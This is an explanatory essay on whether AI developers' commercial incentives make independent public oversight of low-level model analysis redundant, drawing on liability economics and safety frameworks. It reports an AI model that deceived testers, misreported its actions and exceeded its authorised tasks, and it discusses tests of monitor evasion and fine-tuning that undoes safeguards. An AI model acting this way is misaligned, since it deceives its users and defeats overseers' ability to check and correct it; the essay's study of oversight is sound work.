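# Do AI developers' commercial incentives make independent public oversight of low-level AI analysis redundant?

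## What is low-level AI analysis, and when would public oversight of it be redundant?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Most people see only the models' outputs, such as a chat reply, a block of code or a form filled in on a website. Low-level AI analysis is the study of the numbers that make up a model, the data used to train it and the records of its use. Developers are best placed to do this work because they hold this material.

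People disagree about whether governments should also do low-level AI analysis, or at least check the analysis developers do. Some argue that developers already have every commercial reason to find dangerous faults in their own products, so a public body would duplicate their effort. Others argue that companies spend too little on preventing harms to others, and that nobody outside a company can tell how careful it has been.

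### What there is to look at

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An analyst with direct access to the weights can run tests that chatting with the model doesn't allow. One is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. If a model refuses to explain how to build a weapon, fine-tuning can show whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse, which an analyst can't tell from the refusal alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. The weights also let an analyst compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output, and use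 them to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. Some of those inputs look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular input. They are a main object of study in interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Casper and colleagues illustrate their use with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. The auditor can question the model and look for examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. An auditor with access to the activations can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier succeeds, that is much better evidence that the model will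 not pander in this way. Such methods are still unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers, describes monitoring a model's internal computation as an efficient way to detect deception, but adds that current monitors lack robustness.

Developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An analyst can use them to see when a behaviour first appeared and to compare the model before and after a supposed fix. Access to the training data can help an analyst find the cause of a fault that testing only reveals. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who searched widely used training sets and found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. An analyst can also check whether the training data included questions from a safety test, which would make a good score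 weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called reasoning traces or chains of thought, before they answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these traces can help an evaluator tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. But a trace is a poor substitute for the computation itself. According to Casper and colleagues, the justifications language models give when asked about their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

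Finally, monitoring logs record the prompts a model received in use, the software tools it called, and the alarms it set off. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, counts them among an investigator's basic materials. Unlike test results, the logs show what the model did when a customer was relying on it.

### Who can look, and how far in

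Black-box access lets an analyst send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. With white-box access, the analyst can also inspect and alter the model's internals, including its weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and compare it to judging software without reading its source code.

Grey-box access lies between the two, but sources define it differently. Charnock and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics* uses it for the logs and settings available to a business that deploys somebody else's model. Sources also classify reasoning traces differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, class them as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues allow that a black-box tester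 sometimes receives them. A mention of "grey-box testing" in a press release therefore reveals little about what the testers could access.

An analyst also needs more than deep access to a model. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time separately, and a tester can have plenty of one but little of another. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

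Of those two outside testers, Apollo is a private assessor, meaning a non-governmental organisation, for-profit or not, that examines developers' models or practices. The Institute is a public body, which governments fund and hold to account. The developer can also do the analysis itself, and it has much better access. *AI Forensics* describes the typical white-box investigator as the model's owner, and the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, although a few government institutes had begun to test deeper access. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, the essayist haleymoller argues that this gap changes the research, because outsiders drop questions they would need internal access to answer.

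A public body can either do the analysis itself, with its own staff working on the weights or the logs, or check the developer's analysis by reading the results, rerunning some of them and asking what the developer left out. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. A body that does the analysis takes on all three steps, while one that checks the developer's analysis can leave the first two to the developer and judge the evidence itself.

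Checking probably takes less staff time, but it has its own difficulties. Brundage and colleagues describe a "completeness problem", in which the checker has to confirm that the developer has disclosed every relevant system and training run, even though the developer is the one who knows what exists. The checker also needs a definite claim to check, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that it would have one. She writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

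### The case for redundancy

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument against public oversight goes like this:

1. Harmful failures cost developers money. Customers leave, victims sue, and engineers have to repair the model.
2. Developers therefore look for such failures, and they look in the right places, since they hold the weights, the data and most of the expertise.
3. A public body would look for the same failures with the same methods, or with worse ones.
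4. So a public body would only repeat the developers' work.

This argument is reasonable, and some of its support comes from people who reject its conclusion. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) calls for independent testing, but it also reports that most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Brundage and colleagues also want outside auditors, but they expect most governments to struggle to recruit and keep the experts they need. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often commission outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the companies expect to gain from finding faults.

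The word "harmful" in the first premise is a problem, because a failure can do great harm without doing much of it to anyone the developer has to satisfy. An externality is a harm from a firm's activity that falls on people who are neither the firm nor its customers. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer demands a refund or goes elsewhere, and the developer notices. If the same assistant helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients can't respond that way because they aren't the developer's customers. A court may make the developer pay for some of that damage, but the developer leaves out whatever it doesn't expect to pay for when it decides how hard to look for such failures. Stein and colleagues, following the economist Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, hold that externalities of this kind require government intervention. One anonymous participant in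 *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, described an extreme case in which a developer could earn trillions from AI powerful enough to automate the economy, but no one would hold it liable if that AI led to human extinction. That is one expert's opinion about an extreme scenario, but the same problem arises whenever a developer expects to pay for less than the full damage.

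The other economic idea is information asymmetry, which exists when one side of a transaction knows more about the goods than the other. George Akerlof's 1970 paper illustrated it with used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a middling price, owners of good cars decline to sell, and bad cars take over the market. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models. When buyers cannot tell a well-governed model from a badly governed one, they stop paying extra for good governance, and badly governed models crowd the market. Brundage and colleagues add that a careless developer can make much the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. The commercial incentive can therefore weaken even when customers bear the harm, because they cannot reward care they have no way of observing. Policymakers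 also have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Three tests, and two imperfect checkers

Engineers call a backup system redundant and mean it as praise. Here the word has its everyday sense. Public oversight is redundant if it adds nothing to what the developer's own work already supplies, and there are three things that it might add:

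1. Does outside work detect faults that the developer misses?
2. Does it add pressure to act on what is found?
3. Does it give the public knowledge it can trust?

These questions are similar to the purposes Casper and colleagues give for audits, which include identifying problems, encouraging responsible development and increasing transparency. Oversight is not redundant if the answer to any of the questions is yes. It may still take more money and effort than it is worth, but that is a separate objection from redundancy.

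Commercial pressure matters because a company can find a fault and release the model anyway. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outside reviewers change this only if their findings have consequences. Hatheway raises this objection to a federal vetting scheme for new models that the Trump administration was considering in May 2026, because a review would not necessarily have blocked a release.

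What the public learns depends as much on who controls publication as on who runs the tests. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece, proposes that evaluators keep control of their technical conclusions, companies be allowed to correct errors, and an independent reviewer decide what to withhold for security. Without rules like these, readers have to take a developer's reassurance on faith, even when the science behind it is good. Brundage and colleagues note that favourable findings from a credible outsider can also help to clear a company that behaved responsibly.

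A weak checker can find dangerous faults that a stronger one misses. Suppose a model has 100 such faults, and the developer misses 20 of them while an outsider working alone misses 50. The number that escape both depends on how many of the developer's 20 the outsider also misses.

| How the misses overlap | Faults the developer finds | Faults the outsider finds | Outsider's finds that are new | Faults that escape both |
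|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider misses everything the developer misses | 80 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| The misses are independent | 80 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| The outsider catches everything the developer misses | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

The outsider catches 50 of the 100 faults in every row. If its misses are independent of the developer's, it catches half of the 20 faults that the developer missed, so 10 percent of all faults escape (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). Although the outsider is the weaker checker, it halves the number of faults that escape. If the two overlap completely, the developer has already found all 50 of the faults that the outsider finds, and 20 percent still escape. The outsider's overall catch rate hardly matters, because the share that escapes is the developer's miss rate multiplied by the outsider's miss rate *on the faults that the developer missed*.

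An outsider who reruns the developer's own tests on materials the developer selected is likely to end up in the top row. One who brings different expertise has a better chance of ending up in a lower row. Sharing information can help if the outsider uses it to look elsewhere. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who know what internal evaluations found can focus on what those evaluations left out. Even in the top row, the outsider has a list of 50 real faults and can ask the developer which of them it has fixed and which it has told anyone about.

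## Why do developers analyse their own models, and what does that analysis achieve?

Developers mostly analyse their models without being legally required to, even though the work takes staff time and computing power and can delay a launch. The commercial explanation is that they expect a faulty model to cost them more than finding the fault would.

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its coding assistant will fail badly, which would cost the company $500 million in lost customers, damages and repairs. A round of analysis that halves the chance is worth $25 million to the developer (0.05 × $500 million). If the round costs $15 million, the developer will pay for it without a regulator asking. The more a failure would cost the developer, the more reason it has to spend money on analysis.

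### How failures cost developers money

Developers lose money most directly when a product is too unreliable to sell. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems. They expect market forces, more than regulation, to cause this shift, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors for businesses to find it worth paying for.

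Buyers may also avoid a model when nobody can rule out serious faults. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, where a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage lending the obstacle is legal, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. In 2021 a US national security commission warned more broadly that if AI systems behave unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them and operators won't use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* repeats this warning. On this view, developers lose money both from a model's faults and from being unable to rule them out.

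A careless company can also lose its market to a more careful one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, pulled ahead. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes, but their example covers only four companies, including Tesla. They also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. A regulator imposed that penalty, so the example supports public oversight about as well as it supports relying on the market.

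Lawsuits and fines are another cost, though it is hard to say how large. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A $1 million fine won't change how a company of that size behaves, but a large damages award might.

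Developers can also lose staff who think the company is careless, as OpenAI did when some of its researchers left and founded Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, Amodei recalls that he and his colleagues didn't feel that the leadership was taking their concerns seriously, so they left to do the work on their own. Their departure also gave OpenAI a competitor, and Bloomberg now describes the two companies as fighting over the same business customers.

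Finally, a serious failure might bring regulation that costs the whole industry money. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord leaves open the possibility that the government will later turn the accord's steps into law. The companies therefore have a reason to show that voluntary work is enough. But earlier the same day Trump had promised that the government would not support "guardrails" or limit AI development, and his repeated promises of this kind give developers less reason to fear regulation.

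### What a developer gains by looking inside a model

Developers test their models to avoid these losses, but they could do much of that testing by giving a model tasks and watching what it does. They need another reason to pay for work on the model's internals. The main commercial use of that work is debugging, which means finding out why a model fails so that engineers can fix the cause.

Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers analyse their models. A model learns more concepts than it has neurons (its small computing units) and mixes the concepts together, so the researchers can't simply read off what each neuron does. Instead, they use the sparse autoencoder, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons that match concepts a person would recognise, which they call features. To see what a feature does, they can strengthen it and watch how the model changes.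 When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers can also trace how groups of features, called circuits, lead from a question to an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggers the one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together trigger Austin. If a model got such a question wrong, an engineer could use the circuit to see whether the model had picked the wrong state or the wrong capital for the right state, which the answer alone wouldn't always reveal.

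In an Anthropic test of these methods, one team deliberately gave a model a bad tendency, such as exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a fault to find, while an analyst examining a new model before launch doesn't know whether there is one.

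When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had also identified only a small share of the concepts in its models. It had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share at about 3 percent at most. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

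Customers would plausibly pay for some of the repairs that interpretability might make possible. The Federation of American Scientists' memo lists three: replacing outdated facts, removing secrets that a model has memorised, and blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Engineers already have ways to do the first two, but these can make the model worse at other things. Amodei writes that developers can currently discover jailbreaks only by trial and error, whereas a good enough view of the model's internals might let them block whole classes at once.

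Amodei also appeals to his competitors' self-interest. He writes that Anthropic will try to make interpretability a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, and that rivals who don't like this should invest in it too. This is a good argument for companies to do more of the work now, but it explains less well why Anthropic started. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said, with some hedging, that the early work had no commercial value. A company that cared only about revenue might well have waited for somebody else to do it.

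The Federation's memo reaches a similar conclusion, recommending that the US government make interpretability a strategic priority in its national research plan. That category is meant for risky research that industry is unlikely to do because it may bring no immediate returns. So developers may have much less reason to pay for the years of research needed to produce a method of analysis than to use the method once it is mature.

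### How far the advocates take the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known advocates of commercial incentives, still see a role for outside checks. They give developers, along with the businesses that deploy AI, the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They think market forces will often provide an adequate incentive, and they want safety regulation to cover the cases where market forces fall short, such as when a company is so large that it does enormous damage before its carelessness puts it out of business.

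Narayanan and Kapoor's example of market failure is social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a social harm, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. If they are right, a developer can have strong reasons to stop its coding assistant from deleting files but fairly weak ones to study whether its chatbot slowly makes users more isolated.

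In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the same two writers oppose heavier intervention. They argue that restrictions on what companies may release would work for only a few months before others caught up, and that the government's powers would tend to keep growing. They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. But they also support transparency and auditing requirements, which they list among the measures that both sides support.

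Amodei similarly thinks it is too early to require interpretability "brain scans" of models by law, since nobody knows what such a law should specify. But he wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model, so that outsiders can see which companies are behaving more responsibly. Disclosure would add to public knowledge even if it revealed no new faults.

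The Trump administration goes further than either. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But the accord they were celebrating doesn't rely on the developers alone. As Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* explains, each company is to have:

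- internal controls on its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- outside auditors or evaluators who check them again
- an independent board committee that reads the reports of both

The outside auditors would have little to do if developers' own analysis were enough. The accord supports the narrower claim that companies need outside checks but can arrange them voluntarily, without a public body. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies had already taken some of the steps in some form or had promised to. They also quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that so much faith in self-policing is wise and wants assurance that the companies' intentions match the public's interest.

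Asimov Addendum's *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* attributes the risks of AI to competition for profit and market share, the same forces that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to keep AI under control. Both could be right about different faults, because the pressure to please customers can make a model more reliable while the pressure to launch first leaves other problems unexamined.

### What OpenAI tests before a launch

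Developers publish a good deal about their internal analysis in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with its flagship model on September 3. About 50 of the card's first 70 pages cover alignment (whether the model does what its developer and users intend) and monitorability (how easily a monitor can catch the model misbehaving).

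Many of the alignment tests concern faults that customers would eventually notice. OpenAI tested whether the model deceives users about its coding work, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, whether it obeys restrictions and warnings, and whether it avoids a tempting but forbidden shortcut while working on difficult hacking problems. OpenAI also used traffic from the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how the model would misbehave in deployment.

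Many developers monitor their models by reading the reasoning traces, but this fails if a model can keep its plans out of the trace. In the chapter on monitorability, OpenAI therefore tested how far the model can control what it writes there and whether it can evade a monitor. Few customers would ask for such tests, which suggests that OpenAI looks beyond the faults that directly lose sales. It may be taking a long view of its profits, or its researchers may care about the problem for other reasons.

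OpenAI also brought in outsiders. The card has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and another on the Institute's evaluation of monitorability. Asking a public body to study its monitoring suggests that OpenAI expected the Institute to do more than repeat the company's own work.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

The best evidence that a developer will act on bad results came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking for instructions.

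The model was better in other respects. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it completed complex tasks more capably and was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. So OpenAI gave up a model that customers would have found more useful in some ways, just before its annual developer conference. That commercial sacrifice counts against the view that developers always put the launch first.

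It is unclear how much one can conclude from OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. Customers would have encountered both faults. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product regardless of any danger to outsiders, so this is where the commercial incentive should work best. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after a summer of security incidents, and might have decided differently in a quieter year. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

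The sacrifice was also temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks later, and claimed it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A short delay may have hurt the company much less than the damage a deceptive agent could have done to its reputation. That fits the commercial case well, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the fix took two years.

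The public had to rely on OpenAI's account of most of this. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports don't identify them. Oversight might add detection, action and knowledge that outsiders can check. OpenAI supplied the first two in this case, but little of the third. The faults Jain described were in the model's behaviour, so the episode is weak evidence that examining a model's internals is commercially worthwhile.

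According to Basu, the New York Times reported the day after the cancellation that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. Basu also notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would delay the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman seems to expect that public shareholders would make such decisions harder.

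### Does some analysis mean enough?

Developers do some analysis, and sometimes act on it at a cost. That doesn't show they do enough, as the invented example shows, though people who call public oversight redundant often infer that it does. The first round of analysis in the example cut the chance of failure from 10 to 5 percent and was worth $25 million to the developer. A second round that halved the chance again would save the developer only $12.5 million (0.025 × $500 million), less than the $15 million it would cost, so the developer would stop after the first.

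Stopping is sensible if the $500 million is all the harm the failure would cause. But if the failure would also cost people outside the company $1.5 billion, the second round would prevent $50 million of expected harm (0.025 × $2 billion) for $15 million, and the developer still wouldn't pay for it. An observer who saw the first round would learn only that the developer has an incentive to analyse its models. To find out whether that incentive is large enough, the observer would have to look at the analysis that developers don't do.

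Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These low scores measure a young industry against a standard from industries with decades of practice. It is more telling to compare each developer with what others already do. Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best developer on every criterion.

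| Area | Median developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The overall ceiling is three times the median. It counts only commitments that at least one developer has made, so it's hard to argue that they are all impractical. If commercial incentives were pushing developers to adopt whatever works, we would expect them to copy each other more. Some of the practices may not be worth copying, but we can't tell from the scores, because Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

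The widest gap is in governance, which includes who inside a company can challenge a decision to release a model. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own rules. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. If a safety team at such a company finds a serious fault, no written rule requires anyone senior to act on it. Executives can then dismiss warnings, as OpenAI's reportedly did.

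The frameworks also show which dangers developers plan to look for. Most cover a fixed list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and score near zero on commitments to search for unidentified risks. On loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators and they can't stop it, the frameworks mostly describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

Developers also study some dangers that would mostly harm people other than their customers, such as biological weapons, which the frameworks cover. But governments and the press have worried about those weapons for years, so a developer linked to an attack could expect severe punishment. Developers face no such pressure over a danger that nobody has identified yet. The frameworks' vagueness about loss of control is harder to interpret, since the reason may simply be that nobody knows how to prevent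 it.

These scores date from 2025, before the White House accord. If the signatories keep their promises, they should now have internal teams that check their controls and board committees that read the results, and some of the zeros for internal audit should disappear. The accord is less likely to change which risks they look for. According to Hindustan Times, the accord's controls are for risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which the frameworks already cover.

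## Which harms do developers not pay for?

Developers seem to look hardest for the dangers that somebody would punish them for. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much a company will spend on safety when it expects to pay for only part of the harm, and how far that spending falls short of what would be best for everyone.

### The developer's sum and society's

Suppose a developer spends an amount x on safety before releasing a model, including the cost of studying the model's internals. The model may still cause a disaster that does harm H, with a probability p(x) that falls as x rises. The developer expects to bear a share s of the harm, through damages, fines and lost business, and other people bear the rest. If the developer cares only about its own costs, it picks the x that minimises

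x + s·H·p(x)

Society as a whole would do best with the x that minimises

x + H·p(x)

which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls the efficient level of care. The two sums differ only in s.

In an invented example, the disaster would do $100 billion of harm, and the developer would bear 5 percent of it, or $5 billion. If the developer spends x on safety, the chance of disaster is p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x/k), where k is $50 million. The chance is 10 percent with no spending, and each further $50 million cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent.

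The developer keeps spending until another dollar spent on safety reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. On this curve, that happens when the remaining risk equals k/(s·H). The developer therefore stops at a risk of 1 percent ($50 million / $5 billion), after spending about $115 million. Society would want it to continue to 0.05 percent ($50 million / $100 billion), which takes about $265 million in total.

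| Share of the harm the developer bears | What it spends | Risk that remains | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $35 million | 5% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $115 million | 1% | $1 billion |
| 20% | $184 million | 0.25% | $250 million |
| 50% | $230 million | 0.1% | $100 million |
| 100% | $265 million | 0.05% | $50 million |

A developer that bears 5 percent of the harm spends 43 percent of the ideal amount on safety but leaves 20 times the ideal risk. A safety budget is therefore a poor guide to how much danger remains. Spending the other $150 million would prevent $950 million of expected harm, but the developer would bear only $47.5 million of that harm itself, so it doesn't spend the money.

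Nobody knows how risk actually falls with spending for AI, and a different curve would give different amounts. But as long as each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, a developer that pays for less of the harm will stop spending sooner.

### How the share gets so small

A few ordinary obstacles can leave a developer paying for only 5 percent of the harm done with its model. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid. Most of the victims aren't the developer's customers, so they can make the developer pay only by suing. Perhaps the victims of half the harm find out that an AI model was involved, and half of those can prove which one. If the courts then put 20 percent of the blame on the developer and the rest on the criminal, the developer pays for 5 percent of the harm (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2).

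Developers may pay even less for harms made up of many small losses. If a model helps scammers take $20 from each of 50 million people, the total loss is $1 billion, but few of the victims will hire a lawyer over $20.

Customers can also struggle to prove what caused their loss. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that the developers' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). A court in such a case has to separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of everything else in the person's life. The family may have the conversations, but the developer has the results of its own tests of how the model responds to vulnerable people.

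Existing law gives some protection to people who aren't customers. According to a commentary in Lawfare, American tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm anyone they foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. If a developer's carelessness leads to physical injury or property damage, the victims can sue, so developers already face considerable liability. But the duty is more limited for emotional and reputational harm, so the law raises developers' costs most for the kinds of harm that are easiest to see.

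### Harms larger than the company

A company may also be unable to pay what it owes. Shavell calls such a company "judgment-proof" and argues that this affects its behaviour before any accident happens. If a company has $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of damage, it treats the accident as costing $30,000, because that is all it can lose.

Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. A serious accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger, and then spend too little on running it safely. A poor enough company will take no care at all. In the $100 billion example, any developer that could pay no more than $500 million would take none.

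Some of the harms people worry about are larger than even the leading AI developers could pay for. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt it. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such catastrophes if doing so costs them real money today.

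Baker thinks this understates the incentive because no company wants to go bankrupt, and he tries to measure that incentive. He assumes that the company would go bankrupt after losing $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill that would disappear in a crisis. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. On a curve like the one above, Baker calculates that the company would spend $13.3 million on prevention, while $35.2 million would be best for society.

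Baker also considers the reasonable worry that compelled spending achieves only half as much per dollar as voluntary spending. In the $100 billion example, closing the gap would then cost $300 million instead of $150 million, which is still far less than the $950 million of expected harm it would prevent.

The judgment-proof problem matters less for smaller disasters. A company that can lose $400 billion could pay for $100 billion of damage in full. If it spends too little to prevent such a disaster, the likelier reason is that it doesn't expect victims to trace the harm and win in court. The limit on what a company can pay becomes the main problem only for the largest disasters. For comparison, another Lawfare article cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

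Nobody would pay for the most extreme harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that even a catastrophe short of human extinction might leave no working courts to hear a lawsuit. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh adds that much of the loss from extinction would fall on future generations. They can't sue, buy anything or vote, so governments as well as developers have a weak incentive to protect them.

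### Could courts and insurers fix this instead?

Governments could try to raise s, the share of harm that developers pay for, without examining any models themselves. If developers paid for all the harm they caused, they would weigh the same costs as society and choose the right level of care on their own. Liability, insurance and taxes can all raise s, but each works only if somebody outside the company knows enough about its models.

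The two main forms of liability are strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, and negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care. An article in Noema favours treating the development of advanced AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which courts apply strict liability. But Shavell finds that negligence works better on companies that can't pay in full for the harm they cause, because they can avoid paying anything by taking proper care.

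Suppose a developer could pay at most $40 billion of the $100 billion. Under strict liability, it would spend $219 million on safety and face an expected loss of $50 million, for a total of $269 million. Under negligence, it would instead spend the ideal $265 million, because it would then owe nothing. Negligence can therefore work even when a developer couldn't pay for the whole disaster. But a developer that could pay only $5 billion would still choose to be careless, because that would cost it $165 million in total.

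This is a strong reply to the judgment-proof problem, but it requires the court to decide which tests of the model's internals a careful developer would have run, and to find out whether this developer ran them. According to the first Lawfare commentary, regulations and industry standards can strongly influence such decisions. A public body that studied models and published what careful analysis involves could therefore make lawsuits more effective without bringing any itself.

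Under negligence, a careful developer that spends $265 million also never has to pay for the $50 million of expected harm that remains, so it may release a model that is worth only $20 million. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, sees an advantage in negligence here, because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. If a model helps to cure a disease, the developer collects only part of the value, so making it pay for every harm might stop it from releasing a model that does more good than harm.

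Courts could also make developers pay for risking disasters that haven't happened. LawAI, a legal research organisation, imagines an AI system that causes 100 people in a clinical trial $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages would be $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. If the court could also award damages for that risk, the developer would have to pay them while it still existed and had the money.

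But someone would have to estimate the 0.2 percent. LawAI suggests that the system may have failed in a fairly harmless way because its goals were narrow, it planned only a short way ahead, or it understood little about its situation. Low-level analysis tries to determine whether explanations like these are correct, and a court that relied on the developer's analysis would be taking the defendant's word about its own liability.

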